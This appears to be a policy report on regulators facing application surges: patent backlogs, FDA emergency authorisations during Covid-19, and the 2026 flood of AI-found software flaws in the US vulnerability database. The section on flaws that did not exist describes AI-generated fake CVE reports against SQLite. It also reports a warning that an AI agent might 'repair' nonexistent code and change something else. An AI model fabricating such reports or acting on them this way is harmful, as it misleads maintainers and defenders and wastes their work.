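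The office has made progress by requiring examiners to review more applications and giving them less training. It wants to get the backlog below 599,000, which would take about three more years at the pace since January 2025. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach that target before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and the examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload could keep that share high.

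Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that examiners under this pressure will grant more patents that they should refuse. The office reported in April that it had exceeded all its quality targets. But GAO had found a year earlier that supervisors' quality reviews probably overstated how well examiners were doing, so good internal scores are only weak evidence of good examination.

AI is taking over part of the patent office's search for earlier inventions. In one pilot scheme, software runs this search before an examiner opens the file, using the application's text and technical category (Zuhn, 2026). Examiners of design patents, which protect how a product looks, use a tool called DesignVision in every search. Their backlog fell by 28% between January 2025 and May 2026, according to USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026), but it isn't clear how much the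 tool contributed. In October, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, predicted that AI agents could help examiners cut the whole review to one year (Graham, 2026, in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

American law recognises only people as inventors. The patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention. In principle this rules out patents on anything an AI system devised alone, but an examiner usually has to take the applicant's word for who had the idea. The rule would therefore be much harder to use against a surge of applications than the requirement that an invention have a real use.

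New applications rose by only 2% in the 2025 fiscal year, to about 475,000, so AI had not caused a flood by then. That total does not show how many of the inventions AI helped to make. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time as Agentic* (Esfandiari, 2026) reported more than 100,000 AI patents worldwide, but that figure appears to count patents on AI technology, whether a person or an AI invented it. The number of applications could also stay flat while each one became longer and harder to examine, as happened with the 350 gene applications.

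## Tests, treatments and vaccines in the Covid-19 emergency

Inventors can sell a product while they wait for a patent, but the makers of Covid-19 tests, treatments and vaccines normally needed the FDA's permission first. In early 2020 the agency had not yet approved any. It used the same emergency power for all three but required very different amounts of evidence for each.

### A lower standard for emergencies

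Since 2004 the FDA has been able to issue emergency use authorisations, which let people use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose, while an emergency declaration is in force. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the health department's internal watchdog, described the legal conditions in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies*. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

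Ordinary approval requires stronger evidence than emergency authorisation. A medical device normally needs a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and a drug needs the substantial evidence from controlled trials that Congress required in 1962. A small study with a promising but uncertain result could meet the emergency standard but not the ordinary one. Accelerated approval can also rest on early evidence, but an emergency authorisation is temporary and ends when the emergency declaration does, or sooner if the FDA revokes it.

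The "may be effective" standard for emergency authorisation is a minimum, and the FDA can ask for more evidence, as it did for vaccines. In March 2020, however, it let makers of antibody tests sell their tests without authorisation.

### Antibody tests on sale before review

The FDA loosened its initially strict rules after they had left the country short of tests. On 4 February 2020 it authorised a diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a day after receiving the complete application. Contamination during manufacturing made the test unusable in many laboratories, yet it remained the only authorised one until 29 February. FDA officials assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using it, and learned on 21 February that only seven were. On 29 February the agency began letting qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests immediately, provided they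 applied for authorisation within 15 business days.

On 16 March the agency went further with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. A company had to check its own test, notify the FDA and supply certain information with the product, but it did not have to apply for authorization. Shah and Shuren gave the agency's reasons in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Doctors were not supposed to use these tests to diagnose a current infection, researchers urgently needed them to find out how far the virus had spread, and the FDA wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. As a form of triage, the FDA left a whole class of products unreviewed because mistakes with them seemed less dangerous.

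Within two weeks, 37 companies had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws of 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. The agency had authorised only 12 antibody tests by 4 May. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval, and others advertised their tests for diagnosis or home use.

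The National Cancer Institute began evaluating antibody tests in its own laboratories. By early 2021, the FDA had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute had evaluated. That share may not hold for all the antibody tests on sale, because the institute did not pick its sample at random.

Even a good antibody test gives many false positives when few people have had the disease. Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of whom have had the virus, take a test that is right 95% of the time. The test correctly identifies about 48 of the 50 but also wrongly identifies about 48 of the other 950, so half the positive results are wrong. A patient who believed a false positive might have stopped taking precautions.

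On 4 May, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA required commercial manufacturers to apply within ten business days. They could keep selling while they waited for a decision. By November the agency had removed 167 tests from its list of permitted tests. It also sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*.

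Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that other factors might have contributed to the flood of antibody tests, but "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen" (quoted in MD+DI's *FDA Lays Out Flaws Made in Initial Antibody Testing Guidance*). Nobody knows how many people received a wrong result or what they did because of it.

The FDA analysed 125 applications from laboratories that had developed their own diagnostic tests, and found problems with the design or the supporting studies in 82, again about two-thirds. Developers' own checks were therefore unreliable for both kinds of test. But the diagnostic laboratories had to submit their data, so reviewers could find the faults, even if patients had already been using the tests for weeks or months.

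### More applications in a month than in a normal year

The FDA's microbiology reviewers normally handle about 100 test applications a year. In the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 emergency requests a month for three months, on top of their usual work. Developers submitted 731 tests between January and May. The FDA authorised 117 by the end of May and another 101 over the following year.

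Many of the applicants were new to regulation. The HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed 237 developers and found that only 28% had ever taken a product through an FDA approval or clearance. Of the 22 developers with experience of both emergency and ordinary review, 20 won authorisation for their first Covid-19 test, compared with 64 of the 159 with no experience. The survey missed many developers, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% of all applications needed revising.

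At first the FDA reviewed everything and helped weak applicants fix their applications. From May it prioritised home tests, tests that could process thousands of samples a day, and tests already on sale without review. It declined to review some others. This reduced the workload, but the FDA did not finalise the policy until October, and by then some developers had waited five months to learn that their tests would not be reviewed.

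The FDA also published templates showing what an application should contain, and cut one of them from 30 pages to nine. Most developers found the templates helpful. But the agency had revised one template six times by the end of May, so by the time a reviewer opened an application, the laboratory's experiments might no longer meet the requirements.

If AI makes products much easier to design, regulators should expect many first-time applicants too. An agency that planned for twice as many applications might then have far more than twice as much work.

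### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

The declaration that allowed emergency authorisation of drugs took effect on 27 March 2020, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. The next day the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, for hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. The evidence came from laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients. On 15 June the FDA revoked the authorisation after concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work and could harm the heart.

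Britain had meanwhile put hydroxychloroquine into a trial called RECOVERY. Between 19 March and 8 June, 11,303 patients joined it at 176 hospitals, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. The drugs in an early version of the plan included hydroxychloroquine, a low-dose steroid and a combination of HIV medicines. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* reports that the organisers could add or drop treatments as evidence arrived, and that they replaced the drug interferon beta with an antibiotic. An independent committee reviewed the results about every two weeks.

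Comparing several drugs with one group of patients on usual care also requires fewer volunteers. Four separate trials, each with 2,000 patients on the drug and 2,000 on usual care, would need 16,000 people, while one trial of all four drugs with a shared comparison group would need 10,000.

On 5 June the investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit for patients in hospital. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports the final figures: 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the plausible range for the drug's effect ran from a 3% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase, so a useful benefit was very unlikely.

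The result for dexamethasone came 11 days later, and doctors adopted the cheap steroid within hours. The trial compared 2,104 patients on the drug with 4,321 on usual care. The overall death rates below come from NEJM Journal Watch, and the other figures come from the RECOVERY Collaborative Group's *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*.

| Patients at the start of the trial | Died within 28 days on dexamethasone | Died within 28 days on usual care |
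|---|---|---|
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but no ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| No help with breathing | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 34 on oxygen. Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them, although the apparent harm could be due to chance. A doctor could hardly have worked this out from experience on one ward.

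Most other trials were too small to have done so either. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* pooled 28 trials of the malaria drugs, with 10,319 patients in total. RECOVERY and a World Health Organization trial supplied 6,569 of them, so the other 26 trials averaged about 144 patients each. If a trial of that size had tested dexamethasone on a typical mix of hospital patients, the expected difference between its two halves would have been two deaths.

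RECOVERY had advantages that most drug trials lack. Because Britain has a national health service, every hospital patient in the country with Covid-19 could potentially take part. The trial measured deaths within 28 days, which are quick to count and hard to misjudge even when doctors know who received the drug, as they did here. The drugs were also mostly old ones with familiar side effects, whereas a newly designed molecule would need earlier tests before doctors gave it to thousands of very ill people.

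The RECOVERY trial also continued after an observational study reported in May that hydroxychloroquine was harming patients. Its committee checked the trial's data and recommended carrying on, and the British regulator agreed within days, according to a statement from the trial. Three of the study's four authors retracted it in early June because they could not verify the data.

The American authorisation let doctors use the drug before anyone knew whether it worked, and their patients' results did little to show whether it did. British doctors started using it at about the same time, but mostly within a trial that produced an answer in 11 weeks. The British approach is probably the pandemic's most useful precedent for handling a surge of new treatments, though drugs can share a comparison group only if they treat the same disease.

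### How vaccines took less than a year

The first two American vaccines, one from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech and the other from Moderna, received emergency authorisation in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) examined how the six companies in the government's vaccine programme saved time.

Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines built on a great deal of earlier research. They use mRNA, a molecule that gives cells temporary instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise that protein. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before, but companies had already tested others in animals and people. They could adapt the method to a new virus largely by changing the instructions, without having to grow the virus itself.

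Vaccine trials usually go through three phases. The first tests safety in fewer than 100 people, the second involves dozens to hundreds, and the third involves hundreds to thousands. Companies normally finish one phase and study the results before paying for the next. In 2020 every company that reached phase 3 started it before phase 1 had ended, although all of them had first collected some safety data from a small group. One company took three weeks to go from phase 2 data to phase 3, which would normally take it six months.

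The companies also began making vaccine in bulk before they knew whether it worked. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. If a vaccine had failed, the public would have paid for millions of useless doses. Two companies told GAO that they usually take these steps in sequence partly to limit financial risk, so some of the delay they avoided would not have made patients safer.

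The FDA shortened its vaccine reviews by reading data as each study finished instead of waiting for a complete file, a practice called rolling review. Pfizer asked for authorisation of its vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later.

The high rate of infection also made the trials faster. A vaccine trial can't show whether the vaccine works until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna's about 30,400. In Pfizer's main analysis, 170 people had caught Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group and eight in the equally large vaccine group. The vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95). If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long, or ten times as many volunteers, to reach the same number of cases.

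Most of the changes that GAO described moved work around in time, but a few removed some of it:

| Step | What companies did in 2020 | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | At least half the companies began human trials without finishing some of them, relying on similar vaccines or running the studies alongside | Some skipped, some done in parallel |
| Finding the lowest effective dose | One company chose a dose likely to work and left this for later | Skipped at first |
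| Three phases of human trials | Later phases began before earlier ones had ended | Done in parallel |
| Large final trial | Tens of thousands of volunteers | Kept in full |
| Safety follow-up before the FDA's decision | A median of two months, where a full licence typically needs at least six | Shortened, then continued afterwards |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Started during the trials | Done in parallel |

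The most important loss was longer follow-up. According to the FDA, most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks, so two months of follow-up was a reasonable compromise, but it was too short to reveal reactions that appear later. The agency gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

The trial would have missed very rare reactions in any case. Early monitoring found severe allergic reactions after about 11 in every million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, giving one dose to each of the trial's roughly 22,000 vaccinated volunteers would produce an average of 0.24 cases. Post-market monitoring found the problem within weeks because millions of people were getting the vaccine and most of the reactions came within 15 minutes.

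The FDA had asked for far more than the legal minimum. It wanted large trials that showed a vaccine's safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling manner", because healthy people would take it. Further delays followed authorisation. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March.

### The work that had to wait

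More than half the staff of the FDA's device centre worked directly on Covid-19, according to its leaders, Shuren and Maisel, in *A Year Into the Pandemic*. In 2020 the centre received over 5,500 emergency submissions and early enquiries and more than 17,000 ordinary ones, a total 38% higher than the year before. It still authorised a record number of novel devices that year, so the emergency did not stop ordinary work everywhere.

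Delays were worst for the types of products where applications had surged. In 2021 the office that reviews medical tests stopped giving most companies pre-application advice on tests for diseases other than Covid-19. It resumed fully in June 2022, according to Diagnostics World News (2022). Companies making protective equipment or ventilators waited up to 120 days for similar advice instead of the usual 70. In a later update, *Emerging From the Pandemic*, Shuren and Maisel reported that review times for new applications had been normal for almost a year.

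The FDA almost stopped inspecting factories. *Drug Safety*, GAO testimony to Congress (Denigan-Macauley, 2021), reports that the agency carried out three inspections of foreign drug plants between the pause in March 2020 and the end of September, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. The FDA missed over 1,000 planned inspections that fiscal year. It partly filled the gap by requesting records, testing samples and relying on European inspectors.

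The FDA had stopped factory visits to protect its staff from infection, not because Covid-19 applications had taken inspectors away from their usual work. A surge of AI-designed drugs would not stop inspections in this way, but the pause shows how a delay in one part of an agency can hold up another. At one point, 48 decisions on drug applications were late because the FDA could not inspect or assess the factories, according to Citeline's *Forty-Eight US FDA Drug Application Decisions Delayed By Pandemic's Deferred Inspections*. Hiring more people to read applications would not have sped up those decisions.

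Inspections were also slow to recover. The FDA inspected 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug plants in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). Both figures were about 36% lower than in 2019. GAO urged the agency to do more to keep its inspectors.

### How much this says about an AI-driven surge

The vaccine programme is a poor guide to what regulators could do for hundreds of unrelated products. It spent about $2.2 billion per vaccine, and at that rate 100 products would cost roughly $217 billion. A drug for a less common disease would cost less, because much of the vaccine money bought doses for the whole country. But no government is likely to pay for mass production of every promising drug before its trial ends.

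Most trials would also be slower than those of the Covid-19 vaccines. Covid-19 was infecting so many people that researchers could measure a vaccine's protection within months. A company with a new drug to slow Alzheimer's disease would still have to wait for patients in the comparison group to decline, however many other companies were running trials.

The FDA's device centre also coped by lending staff from quiet areas to busy ones, which worked because the surge concerned one disease. If AI produced new heart valves, cancer tests and artificial joints all at once, every division would be short of reviewers and none could lend any.

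Emergency authorisation would probably cover few of the products of an AI-driven surge. The government has to declare an emergency over a particular threat, as it did in August 2025 for New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh (FDA). Even a hundred good new blood-pressure drugs would not qualify, because high blood pressure is not that kind of emergency and patients already have adequate approved alternatives.

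The antibody tests are the closest parallel to an AI-driven surge. Many companies, a lot of them new to the FDA, could make similar products quickly and cheaply, while reviewers had more urgent work. But in an AI-driven surge, patients could usually keep using existing treatments while a new one waited for review. Officials would therefore find it easier than in March 2020 to refuse to allow sales before review, at least until a treatment arrived for a disease that had none.

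## AI-found software flaws and the US vulnerability database

Covid-19 caused the surge of applications to the FDA in 2020, but AI tools helped cause a surge in 2026 in reports of software flaws, which are mistakes in code that attackers can use to break into computers. The federal database of these flaws provides the closest thing so far to a real test of whether AI can overwhelm a public agency. The test is imperfect because the database informs people who defend computers but has no role in approving products. A program with a known flaw can stay on sale, and its maker can fix the flaw without waiting for an official.

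### How a flaw gets a number and an analysis

A new flaw first gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the program for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Many software makers can also issue numbers for flaws in their own products. A number such as CVE-2017-0144 lets everyone confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

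The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each new entry into its National Vulnerability Database within about an hour. Contract analysts then add a severity score out of ten, the type of mistake, links to further information and a list of the affected products. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that analysts spend most of their time on the product list, which they compile largely by hand in a format that software can read.

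That format makes the database useful. A hospital with thousands of computers can't read every new entry, but its security software can compare NIST's product lists with the programs the hospital runs. If NIST hasn't analysed a flaw, the hospital has to do the work itself, buy the analysis from a company or risk missing the flaw. In the month to 7 April 2026, the database had about 300,000 visitors a day. Banks also depend on the numbering system to defend themselves and to comply with regulations, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*.

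### From a backlog to triage

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. Then a backlog formed, and it kept growing even as they worked faster:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Analysis almost stops |
| June 2024 | The backlog reaches about 13,000 entries |
| December 2025 | The backlog exceeds 27,000, after a record year in which analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries |
| April 2026 | NIST stops trying to analyse every entry |
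| September 2026 | The year's new flaws pass 67,000 |
| November 2026 | The year's new flaws pass 100,000 |

Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

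Forecasters did not expect this. One of the higher estimates in April was 70,135 flaws for the year, predicted by a Cisco engineer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that even in September, a forecasting site projected only 96,000 by the end of December.

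Based on the published counts, about 30,000 flaws arrived in the eight weeks to mid-November, roughly 3,800 a week. NIST's analysts completed about 800 a week in their record year. The counts come from different trackers, so the ratio is approximate, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close.

NIST changed its policy on 15 April, well before the worst of the surge. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, its analysts now give priority to three classes of flaw. These are flaws that attackers have already used, which CISA lists in a catalogue; flaws in software that the federal government uses; and flaws in "critical software", which includes operating systems, web browsers and tools for backup or remote access.

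All other flaws still get an entry, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. The agency also classed its whole backlog of entries from before March 2026 as unscheduled, without analysing them. NIST also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitter had already scored.

NIST conceded that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". Users can request an analysis by email, which the agency will do as resources allow. If thousands of small clinics used the same appointment software but no federal agency did, a serious flaw in it could go unanalysed until attackers exploited the flaw or somebody emailed NIST, which a small clinic is unlikely to know to do.

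The first class is also limited because a flaw enters CISA's catalogue only after an attack. NIST was sometimes slow to analyse even these flaws. The inspector general checked 226 flaws added to the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025, and found that NIST took more than one working day to analyse 34% of them. The one-day standard was the inspector general's own, but federal agencies have only two weeks to fix these flaws.

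A drug regulator could not simply copy this form of triage. People can still act on an unanalysed flaw because it has a public entry, but a drug would stay off the market if its application were not scheduled for review.

### How much of this AI caused

The backlog began when a contract lapsed. In January 2021 a larger company bought NIST's contractor, which could then no longer bid for the contract because it was reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew about the problem by July 2022, but they did not have a new contract in place until May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed. The new team finished training in November.

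The database was also short of money. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and nothing the following year. The inspector general wrote that the official in charge was unwilling to ask for more. NIST disputed this, saying the division had asked and received one-off sums of about $2.3 million and $2 million, which did not fill the gap.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required completing about 6,200 entries a month, but through 2025 its analysts never completed more than 5,000 in any month. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have completed only about 5,300.

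CISA started its own analysis of new flaws in May 2024, but NIST did not use the results until March 2025, because its system could not show which agency had done the work. The two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

NIST's lawyers complained that the inspector general had ignored AI. They argued that the contract had lapsed just as AI was coming into wide use and discoveries of flaws were multiplying. But the lapsed contract, rather than AI, explains why analysis almost stopped in a particular month. Rising submissions help explain why NIST never caught up afterwards, though AI was only one reason for the rise. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing their own backlogs of unnumbered flaws, and to the first serious scrutiny of some open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.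 Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that VulnCheck and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had also been adding old records.

The evidence for AI's role is much stronger in 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing", which sounds more like an informed judgement than an exact count. Anthropic's flaw-finding programme, Project Glasswing, accounts for very little of this. VulnCheck credited the company with 442 numbered flaws by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. If Bressers is right, most of the surge came from many other researchers and companies using AI tools.

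The number of flaws covered by Microsoft's monthly security updates also rose, from about 100 a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Old records and the ordinary growth of software can't plausibly explain a 14-fold rise at one company within months.

AI probably caused most of the 2026 surge, but NIST was already behind. In 2025 it fell about 6,000 entries short of the year's new flaws, a gap that a team about 15% larger would have closed. To keep up in 2026, it would have needed to more than double its output within a year. That would have been harder to achieve by hiring, since its last new team took six months to train.

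### Flaws that did not exist

In July 2026, somebody using a new GitHub account published a batch of reports of software flaws, many about SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. Several soon had official entries with "critical" severity scores, up to 9.8 out of 10. The security company JFrog then audited 55 reports from the account and concluded that 54 were invented (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

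JFrog's researchers downloaded the versions of SQLite named in the reports they tested and compared the reports' claims with the code. One report cited a mistake on line 3,555 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another described a repair to a file that had not changed. The researchers also built SQLite and ran the reports' demonstrations, none of which triggered a flaw.

JFrog's evidence that AI wrote the reports is weaker, since it comes partly from a commercial tool for detecting AI text. But referring to plausible code that doesn't exist is a well-known mistake of language models.

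The reports got through because the process never required anyone to reproduce a flaw. MITRE accepts submissions through a public form and does not properly check who is sending them. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the project, and complained that it demanded far more proof to remove an entry than to publish one. According to Coopersmith's *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026), MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings.

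SQLite could control its own entries by becoming a numbering authority. When another user suggested this, Hipp replied that it involved too much bureaucracy. Delegation works only if the people given the work have time for it, and a large software company can spare staff more easily than a small open-source project.

The fake entries lasted only days, but they could still waste a lot of work because some companies automatically open an urgent task for every critical flaw. Berger warns that an AI system assigned to such a task might try to repair code that doesn't exist and change something else. One entry also listed the affected product as "n/a", and NIST needs to know the product to decide whether a flaw gets priority under its triage rule.

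The 54 fabricated reports came from one account, so they are weak evidence of the share of false entries in the whole database. Reports from a careful source can be very accurate. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic (2026). An agency that receives both kinds of report needs a quick way to tell them apart, and AI can help with this too. The software company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the SQLite reports through Claude, Anthropic's model, which classified them as fabricated.

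### Few flaws lead to attacks

Attackers never use most software flaws. In 2025 they used 422 of more than 40,000 new ones, or about 1%, according to VulnCheck (CyberScoop, *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*). In November 2026 the company put the share at about 1.4% and described it as stable. It had found in July that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

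If the share of flaws that attackers use holds at 1.4%, the number they use would still rise as the total grows, from about 670 of the 48,150 flaws in 2025 to about 1,400 of the 100,222 in 2026.

Other researchers disagree about how fast the number of exploited flaws is rising. Cisco's Talos security researchers found that new flaws had risen by 105% in a year, but additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had risen by only 37%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had also grown by almost 100%. The share of flaws that were exploited fell by a third on Talos's figures and hardly changed on Google's, so the danger has grown no faster than the number of new flaws.

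At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could examine 1,400 flaws in less than two weeks, but nobody knows in advance which 1,400 will be attacked. If NIST waits for an attack, its analysis comes too late for the first victims. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant found that patches, the updates that fix flaws, arrived an average of seven days after the attacks.

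Severity scores are poor predictors of which flaws will matter. The inspector general had two cybersecurity specialists score each of 69 flaws, and their detailed ratings matched for only eight. An AI model was about as inconsistent. NIST objected that its analysts train for months and check each other's scores. The result still suggests that users lost less than it might seem when NIST stopped giving second opinions on severity. The product lists are harder to replace, because CISA stopped making its own in December 2024 and NIST is now the only federal source.

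### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

However good the analysis, a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it. In open-source software, the project's maintainers usually do this. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported to them. The May figures below come from a message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project, and the November figures come from Anthropic's page.

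| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still waiting for a fix almost tripled. By November, Anthropic had also found about 38,000 possible flaws, most of which outside reviewers had not yet checked. Reporting them all at once would greatly lengthen the maintainers' queue without making anyone safer.

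These totals are rough. Some of the reported flaws may be false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling anyone. VulnCheck found that the numbered flaws and advisories in Anthropic's public ledger did not add up to the claimed 421 fixes. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its count of reported flaws (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Most of the reported flaws would remain open even after corrections of this size.

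Techzine reported in the spring that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Clinical trials could delay AI-designed drugs in much the same way.

Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. SQLite's experience supports this. Its developers received what they called a huge rush of AI-aided bug reports after a new version came out in April 2026, and needed three more releases to deal with them. By August the reports had become fewer and "increasingly insignificant", according to Voss. But SQLite is one unusually well-tested program, and people are using AI to write a lot of new code that will have its own flaws. A surge of inventions might last even longer, because each invention can make others possible.

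### What the government has tried

In August 2026 NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the database, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The agency is also building a system of AI agents to help its analysts, and it planned to present early results in September (NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026)). Using agents is the most promising response, because compiling product lists is repetitive work that a person can check. But it comes late, as the backlog was already two and a half years old when NIST asked for ideas.

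CISA published a framework in September for improving the quality of CVE entries. It covers how the CVE Program makes decisions, who takes part, its computer systems and the content of each entry. One proposed measure is how often entries need correcting after publication, which would have counted the fake SQLite reports. The framework sets no targets or deadlines and doesn't require anyone to meet its description of good data.

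The program's funding is also fragile. In 2025, CISA extended MITRE's federal contract just before it was due to expire. An official at the European Union's cybersecurity agency told Help Net Security that a service the whole world uses should not depend so heavily on one possible point of failure. The EU agency is building up its own services alongside the American ones.

The White House responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that opened in July 2026 under the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). It is meant to collect reports of flaws found with AI, check them, remove duplicates and help distribute the most important patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

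Security experts gave Cybersecurity Dive mixed opinions a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that sells AI code protection, saw no need for Gold Eagle and wanted the government to restore CISA's staff instead. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse that filtered reports before they reached maintainers could be valuable. But Gold Eagle sends its reports to a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moussouris said the centre could not afford enough analysts. Unless the centre gets more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months, which would give the government a second backlog. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract hackers.

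Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought worries about false reports were "probably a bit outdated" because people had become better at using AI to filter them. The SQLite case, two weeks after Gold Eagle opened, only partly supports this, because SUSE could recognise the fakes with AI but the official system had already published them. Lorenc saw more value in the government telling people which flaws to deal with and how. That seems right, since officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting and most small organisations don't.

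### A limit on each sender

None of these measures limits how many reports one person can send. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, introduced such a limit in October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) limits each submitter to two papers a month and calls the cap a stopgap.

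Submissions rose despite the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than the month before, while growth of about 3% a month is enough to double submissions in two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the cap, and submissions may normally rise in the autumn. But limiting each submitter doesn't stop the number of submitters from growing, and co-authors can take turns to submit.

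A similar cap at MITRE would at first have stopped most of the 55 reports from that one GitHub account, but MITRE barely checks who is sending a report, so the person behind the fakes could have got round the cap by using more names. The cap would also have done little about the year's other 100,000 flaws, which came from many people and companies.

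## How the FDA would meet a wave of AI-designed drugs

Drug applications can't pile up as quickly as reports of software flaws, because a company has to test a drug on people for years before asking the FDA to approve it. A wave of AI-designed drugs would therefore reach the agency in stages, starting with requests to begin human trials.

### From idea to pharmacy

Most new drugs start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it and test the best candidates in cells and animals. If one still looks promising, the company asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials. These go through the same three phases as vaccine trials, and phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. After phase 3, the company applies for approval.

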